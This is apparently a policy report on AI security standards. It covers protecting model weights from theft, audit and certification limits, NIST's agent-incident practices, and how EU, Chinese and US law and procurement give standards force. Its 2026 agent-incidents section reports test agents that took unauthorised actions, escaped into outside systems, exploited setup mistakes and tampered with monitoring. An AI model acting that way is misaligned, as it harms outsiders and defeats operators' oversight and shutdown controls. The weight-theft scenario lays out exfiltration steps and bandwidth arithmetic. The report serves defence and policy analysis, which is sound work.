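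NIST's work on agent identity starts from the problem that if an employee gives an agent her password and the agent deletes a database, the log will attribute the deletion to her. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, whether an identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue and cancel the cryptographic keys an agent uses to prove who it is. NIST received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

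The Japanese outlet @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (roughly, "The human-in-the-loop cure-all collapses") summarises a NIST post from August on why requiring a person to approve each risky action often fails as a precaution. An AI agent can make so many requests that people approve them without reading. One alternative is a "flight plan", a set of limits on what the agent may do that a person approves in advance. The approver can then review one plan carefully, but somebody has to foresee what the agent will need.

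*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate solutions with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. The principles described the goal well, but developers in late 2026 still had no complete method for reaching it.

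### Protecting model weights from criminals and from states

Suppose a laboratory has a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A criminal group wants to steal and sell them. It tricks an engineer into entering his password on a fake login page, gets into the laboratory's network, finds the servers that hold the weights and copies the files. A state that wanted the same weights could try these methods and many others.

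| Attack step | Relevant requirement | Against the criminal group | Against the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal an engineer's login | Secure authentication (ISO/IEC 27001) | A physical security key defeats the fake page | The state may recruit the engineer |
| Reach the weights | Least privilege and separate environments (ISO/IEC 27001, EN 304 223) | Most stolen logins lead nowhere useful | A software flaw unknown to the maker may get round the access rules |
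| Copy the weights out | Prevention of exfiltration (NIST's catalogue) | A low limit on outgoing data makes copying slow | An insider may carry out a drive |
| Avoid notice | Logging and monitoring (ISO/IEC 27001, EN 304 223) | Unusual traffic sets off an alarm | The state may tamper with the monitoring itself |

The time needed to steal a model's weights depends heavily on the limit on outgoing data. Copying two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, takes 185 days if the laboratory lets only one megabit per second leave the network that holds them, but 27 minutes if it allows ten gigabits per second. Thieves can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, which would cut the 185 days to 46. The limit is therefore useful only if somebody notices the theft before the copying finishes.

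None of the formal standards in the table sets such a limit. ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control on data leakage, and an auditor can check that the laboratory chose a measure and applied it. The laboratory could pass with either limit, as long as its risk assessment supports the choice. This flexibility makes sense because no single limit would suit all the hospitals, banks and small software companies that the standard also has to cover. But someone who knows only that the laboratory meets the standard cannot tell whether theft would take half an hour or half a year.

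RAND, an American research organisation, tried to fill this gap in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
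| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state service on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Stopping our criminal group requires SL3. RAND's advice for that level includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them and setting up a programme to guard against insider threats. Stopping a state that makes the theft a top priority requires SL5, which calls for isolated networks, physical limits on bandwidth and hardware that lets people use a model without reading its weights. RAND judged in 2024 that laboratories could not yet reach SL5 and would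 need years of work and help from governments.

Unlike the management standards, these levels specify how strong the protection should be. But RAND presented its lists of measures as preliminary, and they rest on expert judgement because nobody has tested them with a billion-dollar attack. RAND is not a standards body, so no committee has to keep the levels up to date and no accredited certificate exists for them. A company that says it has reached SL3 may mean that it follows RAND's list or only that it believes it is safe from criminals.

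### How audits work and what certificates leave out

To get a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001, the laboratory hires a certification body. Auditors first read the laboratory's policies and risk assessment to see whether it is ready. They then visit, interview staff and look for evidence that people do what the documents require. The laboratory has to correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

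In accreditation, a national body such as UKAS in Britain examines whether a certifier's auditors are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the rules for certifiers of AI management systems. The accreditation body watches some audits but does not repeat them. Certifiers without accreditation can still sell certificates, and customers may not notice unless they look for the accreditation mark.

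The certificate applies only to the activities and sites in its scope statement. An AI company might certify the service it sells to customers and leave out the computers on which it trains new models. The certificate would be genuine, but it would not cover the protection of unreleased model weights against theft.

Auditors also rely on samples. Suppose the laboratory has 2,000 access permissions, and 20 belong to people who should have lost them. If an auditor examines 25 at random, the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.99²⁵, or 78 per cent. That is acceptable for checking whether the laboratory generally manages access well, but it is poor protection against a thief, who needs only one forgotten account.

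A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, gives more direct evidence of strength. But even if ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success for each could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. The result also applies only to attackers like those the company hired, so ten failures by a small team provide little information about whether a state using 1,000 people would succeed.

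The laboratory also chooses and pays its certifier, which would like to keep the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment covered 473 industrial plants. In the control group, plants hired their own auditors as usual. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

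Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Random assignment rules out the explanation that cleaner plants chose more honest auditors. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. A smokestack is also easier to measure than a security programme. But vague requirements give a friendly auditor more room to interpret them generously, so the problem could be worse in security.

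### Whether certified organisations are more secure

No good study has measured whether AI security standards prevent attacks, so the evidence has to come from older security standards. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme with five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limited user access and protection against malware. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. But companies chose whether to join, and careful companies may have been both more likely to join and less likely to suffer an attack.

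A made-up example shows how far such selection could mislead us. Each year, 1 per cent of 500 careful companies and 10 per cent of 500 careless ones make a claim. The certificate has no effect on claims, but 400 of the careful companies have one and only 20 of the careless ones do. The 420 certified companies then make 6 claims a year, a rate of 1.4 per cent, and the other 580 make 49, a rate of 8.4 per cent. The certified companies' rate is 83 per cent lower, although the certificate caused none of the difference.

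The same arithmetic also suggests that the controls have some real effect. For selection alone to produce a gap of 92 per cent, the companies that certified would have to be at least 12.5 times less likely to make a claim even without certification. In the example, carefulness makes only a tenfold difference, so the gap could never exceed 90 per cent, even if every careful company certified and no careless one did. A 12.5-fold difference is possible if certified companies are also smaller or less attractive targets, but carefulness alone is unlikely to produce it. The controls probably do reduce claims, but by less than the headline 92 per cent.

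Technical evidence points the same way. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University examined whether the five controls would stop attackers from exploiting 200 known vulnerabilities on the networks of small companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them. The researchers compared the same networks with and without the controls, which avoids selection bias. But they studied common attacks over the internet with widely available tools, which correspond to the lowest of RAND's levels. The results therefore support using the controls against opportunists but have little relevance to a state prepared to recruit an engineer.

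Selection can also work in the opposite direction, when untrustworthy companies have the most to gain from a certificate. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was cheap and easy enough to get that dubious sites could buy it to reassure visitors, and it probably did not make those sites worse.

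Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has mostly measured business results. *Information Security and Value Creation* (Podrecca et al., 2022) compared certified American companies with similar uncertified ones and found gains in measures such as profitability. Those gains may explain why companies want the certificate, but they don't show that certified companies are more secure. The number of reported breaches would not be a reliable measure of security either, because a company that starts to monitor its network properly will discover intrusions it used to miss, and can report more breaches even as its security improves.

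Environmental standards have better outcome data because American factories have to report their toxic emissions. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) compared about 3,000 facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 reduced their emissions faster than the others. It tried to adjust for selection by modelling which facilities chose to join. This is better than a simple comparison, but it depends on the model capturing the reasons for joining. But Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved more slowly than non-members.

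ISO 14001 certification required outside audits, while Responsible Care had none at the time. The schemes differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the Gujarat experiment. Standards seem to improve results when somebody independent checks specific things, and to do little when members can join without changing anything.

Researchers could settle much of the doubt about Cyber Essentials by offering free certification to randomly chosen small companies and later comparing their insurance claims with those of companies that weren't offered it. A similar trial isn't possible for the security of model weights, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and a successful theft may stay secret for years. Evidence about their security will have to come mainly from realistic attack tests and from investigations of security failures.

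### The agent incidents of 2026

During tests at several AI companies in 2026, agents took actions that nobody had authorised, and some got into the systems of outside organisations. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts about 30 disclosed incidents at four laboratories, and about half of the incidents affected outsiders. In many cases the companies chose what to disclose, so the real number could be higher.

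No published standard dealt with this failure as a whole, but several contained requirements that could have prevented parts of it. ISO/IEC 27001 has controls for separating networks and test systems. ETSI EN 304 223 requires separate development environments and limits on what an AI system may access. A company that strictly followed them would have left an agent fewer ways out. But these standards mainly address outsiders trying to get in or employees abusing their access. A test environment that keeps intruders out can still have an open route to the internet, and a highly capable agent may find it.

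The general controls also gave a company little help in deciding what to do next. If an agent reaches a stranger's computer during a test, someone must decide whether to shut down that agent or the whole test, what evidence to keep and whom to call. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on such incidents in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports their concerns that ordinary monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorised actions and that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to many services.

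The American government responded on 16 October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It seems to be the first government document about incidents during the training and testing of agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes it more broadly, as the first government effort to give designers and deployers information on reducing the risks of agents, but NIST had been working on agent identity since February.

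Its main new concept is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the limits or human oversight its operator has set. The AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might make an unauthorized payment.

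The definition excludes cases in which an attacker manipulated the agent with hidden instructions. This is sensible, because those cases need a different remedy, but investigators may not know for weeks whether anyone manipulated the agent. "Significant" also has no agreed meaning yet. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to score the severity of incidents but leave a common scale to future work, so two companies may count the same event differently.

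Companies should let agents connect only to addresses on an approved list, route that traffic through a monitored gateway and discard the computing environment after one use. They should take special care with any route by which an agent could copy model weights. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup, including small ones that a human employee would probably never try to exploit.

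The later practices cover what happens once an agent has exceeded its limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should place "canaries", harmless markers that set off an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't. Companies should also have rules for shutting agents down, including when the monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting, they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should share details with the government, voluntarily where no law requires it, and with the public where appropriate.

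Parnes argues that all this leaves the victims exposed. The document does include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, and it advises companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so a company whose computers an agent has entered cannot require anyone to follow them. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells help with investigating and responding to cyber incidents, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

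The ten practices are guidance from three agencies and did not go through a standards body's consensus process. They may become more formal. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The guide would still be voluntary for private companies, and nobody issues a certificate for following it.

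### Where security experts rank standards

In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from July, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to establish how important standards are compared with everything else a country or company could do. They drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. The participants ranked possible projects by importance and cost-effectiveness.

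The agenda recommends technical standards that provide "measurable security baselines", but these did not rank among the ten most important priorities. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states came first, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Several of the top ten would need something like a standard, including common ways to set an agent's permissions, which came third, and methods for auditing AI companies, which came seventh. Specifications for the most demanding kind of attack test ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

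The paper discloses substantial commercial interests among its authors. Three work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI laboratories, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper acknowledges that its recommendations on standards, audits and attack tests could expand the market for the company's services. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents and could benefit from the recommendations on controlling them. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure before checking the methods and recommendations for signs of bias.

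This affects some results more than others. The authors had a reason to rank standards highly, so self-interest does not easily explain why standards are missing from the top ten. The high rankings of audits and attack tests deserve more caution because Irregular sells both. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both this work and RAND's security levels, so the agreement between the two works on protecting weights is only partly independent.

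The rankings are also the opinions of a small group of people, mostly from the field, about what would help, not measurements of what has helped. Still, the order makes sense for the laboratory in our example. The laboratory can use a standard to learn how to make theft slow and visible, but a state with 1,000 people and several years may still succeed. A government can threaten that state with consequences and learn its plans through secret intelligence, which the laboratory cannot do.

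## How law gives standards effect

A laboratory does not break the law merely by ignoring ISO/IEC 27001, but legislators can give a standard legal recognition. The consequences range from a ban on selling products that fail the standard to none. The table lists the forms of recognition from strongest to weakest.

| Form of recognition | What a company must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
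| Mandatory standard (China) | Meet it | The company may not make, sell or import the product |
| Common specification (EU) | Follow it or justify an equivalent solution | No presumption of conformity, and a fine if the company breaches the AI Act |
| Cited harmonised standard (EU) | Nothing, but following it gives a presumption of conformity | The company must show in another way that it meets the Act |
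| Code of practice (EU) | Nothing, but a signatory can use it to show compliance | The company must show compliance in another way |
| Legal defence (Ohio, Texas) | Nothing, but following a recognised framework can help in court | The company loses the defence |
| Duty to disclose (California) | Publish how it uses standards and keep to its own published framework | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
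| Voluntary accord (White House) | Keep a political promise | No legal penalty |

### Mandatory and recommended standards in China

Under China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, mandatory national standards carry the mark GB and cover matters such as health, safety and national security. Recommended standards carry the mark GB/T and are voluntary. But companies must disclose which standards they follow, and their products must meet those standards, so a recommended standard binds any company that has publicly chosen it.

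China's Cyberspace Administration has required online services to label AI-generated content since September 2025. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to do this, including the visible label on a picture and the hidden record in its file.

GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 with unusually specific thresholds. Providers had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent had to be acceptable. They also had to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent. Many companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. If officials expect these tests, companies have little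 freedom to skip them, even though the standard is only recommended.

An auditor can easily check such thresholds, but they mostly concern content, including political content. *Anquan* again covers very different things here. A chatbot could do well on both tests even if its weights were stored on a poorly secured server.

### Citation and the presumption of conformity

The EU has relied on standards in product law since 1985. Legislation states what a product must achieve, and standards supply the technical detail. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act follows this model, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data protection and online platforms.

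The European Commission requests standards on particular articles of the EU AI Act and cites those it accepts in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. The annex matters because the presumption of conformity in *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies only to requirements the standard covers.

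The presumption moves the burden of proof. Suppose an authority and a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, disagree over whether the provider checked its data properly, and the evidence is evenly balanced. If the provider followed a cited standard, it should win, because the authority has to disprove conformity. A provider that used its own method would have to convince the authority that it was good enough. Ignoring the standard is not an offence, but breaching the Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026).

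*Article 41* lets the European Commission write common specifications as a fallback if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no cited standard exists or is likely to appear soon. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They are somewhat more binding, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

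The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, records that the Commission had no plans to use its power to write common specifications, even after CEN and CENELEC missed an extended deadline in August 2025. Writing them would probably have needed many of the same experts, and taking those experts from a committee that was already late might have delayed everything further.

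### What EN 18286 gives a provider

EN 18286:2026, on the quality management system that Article 17 requires, was the first AI Act standard to complete this process. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a standard for providers in every sector.

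Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells software for sorting job applications, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as an example of a high-risk use. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the standard with Article 17 of the Act and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 about a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The standard also lets a company select its controls, including those on data management. The company would have to add procedures that set out, for instance, who decides whether a fault is a serious incident and who reports it.

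Once a company that sells recruitment software follows EN 18286, an authority that considers its quality management inadequate should have to prove it. The company still needs records to show that it follows the standard. Following the standard does not establish that the software itself complies, because a company with an exemplary quality system could still sell software that unfairly rejects older applicants. The company must show by other means that its training data were suitable, that a recruiter can overrule the software and that the system resists attacks.

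The Act's wording also leaves a gap. Article 40(1) gives the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. A paragraph added to Article 40 in 2026 refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections, so legislators evidently assumed that the presumption covers Article 17. A court would probably agree, but a provider that relies on EN 18286 in a dispute may have to argue the point.

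The citation does not change who checks the software either, because sellers of recruitment software assess their own conformity with or without a standard. Some manufacturers of regulated products can avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, but only if the standards or common specifications cover every requirement in Section 2. EN 18286 covers how the provider is organised, so applying it alone is not enough. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that avoiding an outside assessment in this way would not take a product out of the high-risk class.

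Some providers can show that they meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements without waiting for prEN 18282. If a high-risk AI system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and meets that law's conditions, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

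### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties, with another year for AI in regulated products. That month, the Commission had not yet cited any standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

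Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Without a standard, each provider would have had to decide for itself what was appropriate, and some would have paid to redo the work once the standard was published. National authorities might also have interpreted the word differently, so the same product could have passed in Spain and failed in Poland.

Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have begun after a decision that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. The final law fixes those dates, so the duties will begin even if the cybersecurity standard is still missing. This gives companies less protection if the standards are delayed again, but it also removes an incentive to delay them. Some of the engineers who write the standards work for companies that the law will burden, and those companies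 could have gained time by writing slowly if the start had depended on the standards.

The postponement also has a lasting effect, because the duties do not apply to high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified that a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and design. A longer postponement therefore lets more products qualify for the exemption. The exemption probably matters more for a hospital scanner with a fixed design than for an online service whose maker keeps redesigning it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their systems are otherwise exempt.

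### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable of these models and their physical infrastructure, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule on protecting weights. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It relied instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

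A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the recitals of the Omnibus state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. If the AI Office, which supervises these models, doubts that a signatory's security is adequate, citing the code does not shift the burden of proof to the Office. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

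The code's security chapter improves on ISO/IEC 27001 by requiring signatories to state which attackers their protection should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside groups. This resembles RAND's method of defining security by the attacker, although the code leaves much of the choice of measures to the developer.

Other parts of the code leave more room for interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a developer to allocate responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the European Commission published in October, offers a legal analysis and a checklist for that allocation because, according to the report, this is where clarification is most needed.

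Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it must still obey the Act and find its own way to show compliance. The AI Office can fine any developer of general-purpose models that breaches the Act.

### Defences and disclosure in American states

American states have mostly given standards effect by rewarding companies that follow them. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family or NIST's catalogue of controls. The defence is weaker than the European presumption because the company has to prove that it conformed. It also concerns personal information, so it would not help a laboratory sued over what a thief did with stolen model weights.

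A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to look for their own violations. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a broader defence that also named ISO/IEC 42001, but the state postponed the Act in 2025.

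These laws spare legislators from writing technical rules and let small companies choose a framework they can afford. But the defence depends on conformity, and NIST's framework was not written as a list of pass-or-fail requirements. A court would have to decide what "substantially complies" means, probably after hearing competing experts. As long as few cases reach court, the defence gives companies more reason to keep good documents than to improve their security.

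California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they use national and international standards and how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer. A developer could legally make little use of a particular standard, but it would have to say so publicly. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

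California and Illinois both turned to outside audits in 2026. An audit makes it harder for a developer to evade a duty to follow its published framework, because outsiders cannot otherwise see how it stores its model weights. The audit's value still depends on the criteria the auditor uses. If the auditor checks a developer only against its own framework, one that promised little will pass more easily than one that promised more.

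### What auditors under the White House accord could check

The same problem affects the accord that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

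A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting rules, so two competent auditors will usually reach similar conclusions. AI auditors can choose from several sets of criteria, but ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October all leave much of the required level of security unspecified. RAND's security levels are another option, but nobody accredits auditors to test against them.

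Unless the six companies agree on a common standard, their favourable reports could describe different levels of protection. Combining these documents would be better than using any one of them alone. ISO/IEC 27001 could supply the basic controls, the October practices could cover agents, and a stated RAND level could set how strongly weights must be protected. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it would also help if someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditor.

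American law gives public promises some force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2014 TRUSTe, the privacy-seal company that Edelman studied, settled the Commission's charges that it had skipped promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases. An AI company that falsely advertised a successful audit could face a similar case. The Commission would find it much harder to act against a company that quietly dropped its auditor without making any false claim about it.

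### International standards in trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can also give an international standard legal weight. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows such a standard and serves certain legitimate objectives, including safety and national security, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

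This rule decided a WTO case that Peru won against the EU in 2002. The EU allowed only one European species to carry the name "sardines" on tins, while an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifying word, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had not used the international standard as a basis for its regulation.

A similar complaint about AI might begin with the EU's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. The EU could reasonably answer that a standard that defines risk by an organisation's own objectives may be an ineffective way to protect the public. Under the sardines ruling, the complaining country would have to prove that the international standard was suitable. It would also have to show that the agreement applies, because the agreement covers goods and an AI model that customers use over the internet may count as a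 service.

A specification can be widely used without qualifying as an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO Appellate Body ruled that an organisation that countries could join only by invitation was not an international standardising body. ISO and IEC should pass that test, but a consortium with restricted membership probably would not. This gives companies a reason to take a successful private specification to ISO.

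The security exceptions are broad. The agreement names national security among the legitimate objectives for regulation, and it lets governments withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. Article XXI of the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect those interests in wartime or another international emergency. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may examine whether such an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself.

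A country could therefore defend its own rules on protecting model weights even if they differed from an ISO standard. Enforcement is also weak. Only governments can bring a case, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a losing country can often block a ruling by appealing. The trade rules give regulators a reason to start from international standards for ordinary AI products, but they will do little to make rival powers follow a common security standard.

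### Whether private bodies end up writing law

In the European system, Parliament and governments adopt the requirements, the Commission decides whether to cite a standard, and companies may comply in another way. The Commission used its power over citation when it refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. Critics object that the system still lets private organisations write law. It does not do so formally, but most companies will not give up the presumption of conformity, so in practice a committee's clauses will largely determine what they do. Some of those clauses settle political questions, such as how much unequal treatment a recruitment system may produce.

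The EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as law for some purposes. In *James Elliott Construction*, a builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin, and the two sides disagreed over a European standard for such stone. The court ruled in 2016 that it could interpret the standard because the Commission had requested it and citation had given it legal effect. It also ruled that the presumption did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone met the terms of the sale. A provider that follows EN 18286 should therefore not expect automatic protection in a customer's lawsuit.

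*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd*, decided in 2022, concerned an EU directive that required manufacturers to measure cigarette emissions by ISO standards. A Dutch campaign group argued that the ISO methods understated what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers cover small holes in the filter. The standards had not been published in the Official Journal. The court decided that they therefore could not bind the general public, but could bind manufacturers, who had access to them through the standards bodies.

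After the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment of March 2024, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged, in a decision on standards for medical devices, that people may request access to harmonised standards. These judgments give the public some power to read a standard and challenge how authorities apply it, but no say while the committee is writing it, which is why the European Ombudsman asked for more openness at that stage. The objection is therefore partly right. Private bodies write most of the text, though they do not have the final say, and the Commission's check depends on its officials noticing weak clauses in long technical documents.

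### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor. The Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 but not this exclusion.

The word "exclusively" narrows the military exemption. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and an airport, the Act covers it, and the company must meet the duties for civilian use. The Act also applies if an ordinary police force later uses an army's system. It does not cover a system built only to find enemy submarines or warn of a missile attack, even if a mistake in that system could alarm a rival state.

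The EU's governments kept national security under their own control, and the AI Act's recitals add that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. This division of powers is reasonable, but it means the legal route from a voluntary standard to an enforceable duty does not cover the systems that most directly affect crisis stability. A defence ministry can still require its suppliers to meet a standard, but it has to do so by contract.

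## How government purchasing gives standards effect

A government can bind its suppliers to a standard without passing a law, because a buyer can put almost any condition into a contract. Defence ministries can do this even for the military systems that the EU's AI Act excludes. Suppose the US Army wants an AI system that predicts which helicopters will need repair. A software company offers to build it on a large developer's language model and run it on a third company's servers.

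### From tender to penalty

The Army starts with a tender, a document that invites bids and names the standards bidders must meet. To protect sensitive but unclassified information, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Holland & Knight's *CMMC Goes Live* explains that each tender involving such information must state which of the programme's three levels applies. Purchases that consist only of off-the-shelf products are exempt.

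The software company must then prove that it meets that level. It enters its assessment in a government database, and a responsible official at the company affirms every year that it still complies. The Army cannot award the contract to a bidder without a current status at the required level, so bidders have to pay for security before they know whether they will win.

The winning contractor passes the requirement on to subcontractors that handle the same information. The company that owns the servers may never have dealt with the Army, but it has to comply if it wants the work.

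Penalties come from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its loss from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case against two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that consultants had told ILC in 2018 and 2024 that its systems lacked dozens of required controls. ILC would have scored −59 and 21 on a scale where 110 means full compliance.

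ILC settled in November 2026 without admitting liability, and its former director of cybersecurity received $2.35 million, about 18 per cent of the settlement. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into ILC's systems. But the company paid almost nine years after the alleged violations began in January 2018. The law gives executives a reason to report honestly, but enforcement depends on an insider being willing to sue and would come much too late to stop the theft of an AI model.

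The same law can apply to claims about AI itself. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns contractors against overstating a model's accuracy or implying that they have validated it in conditions where they have not.

### The American preference for voluntary standards

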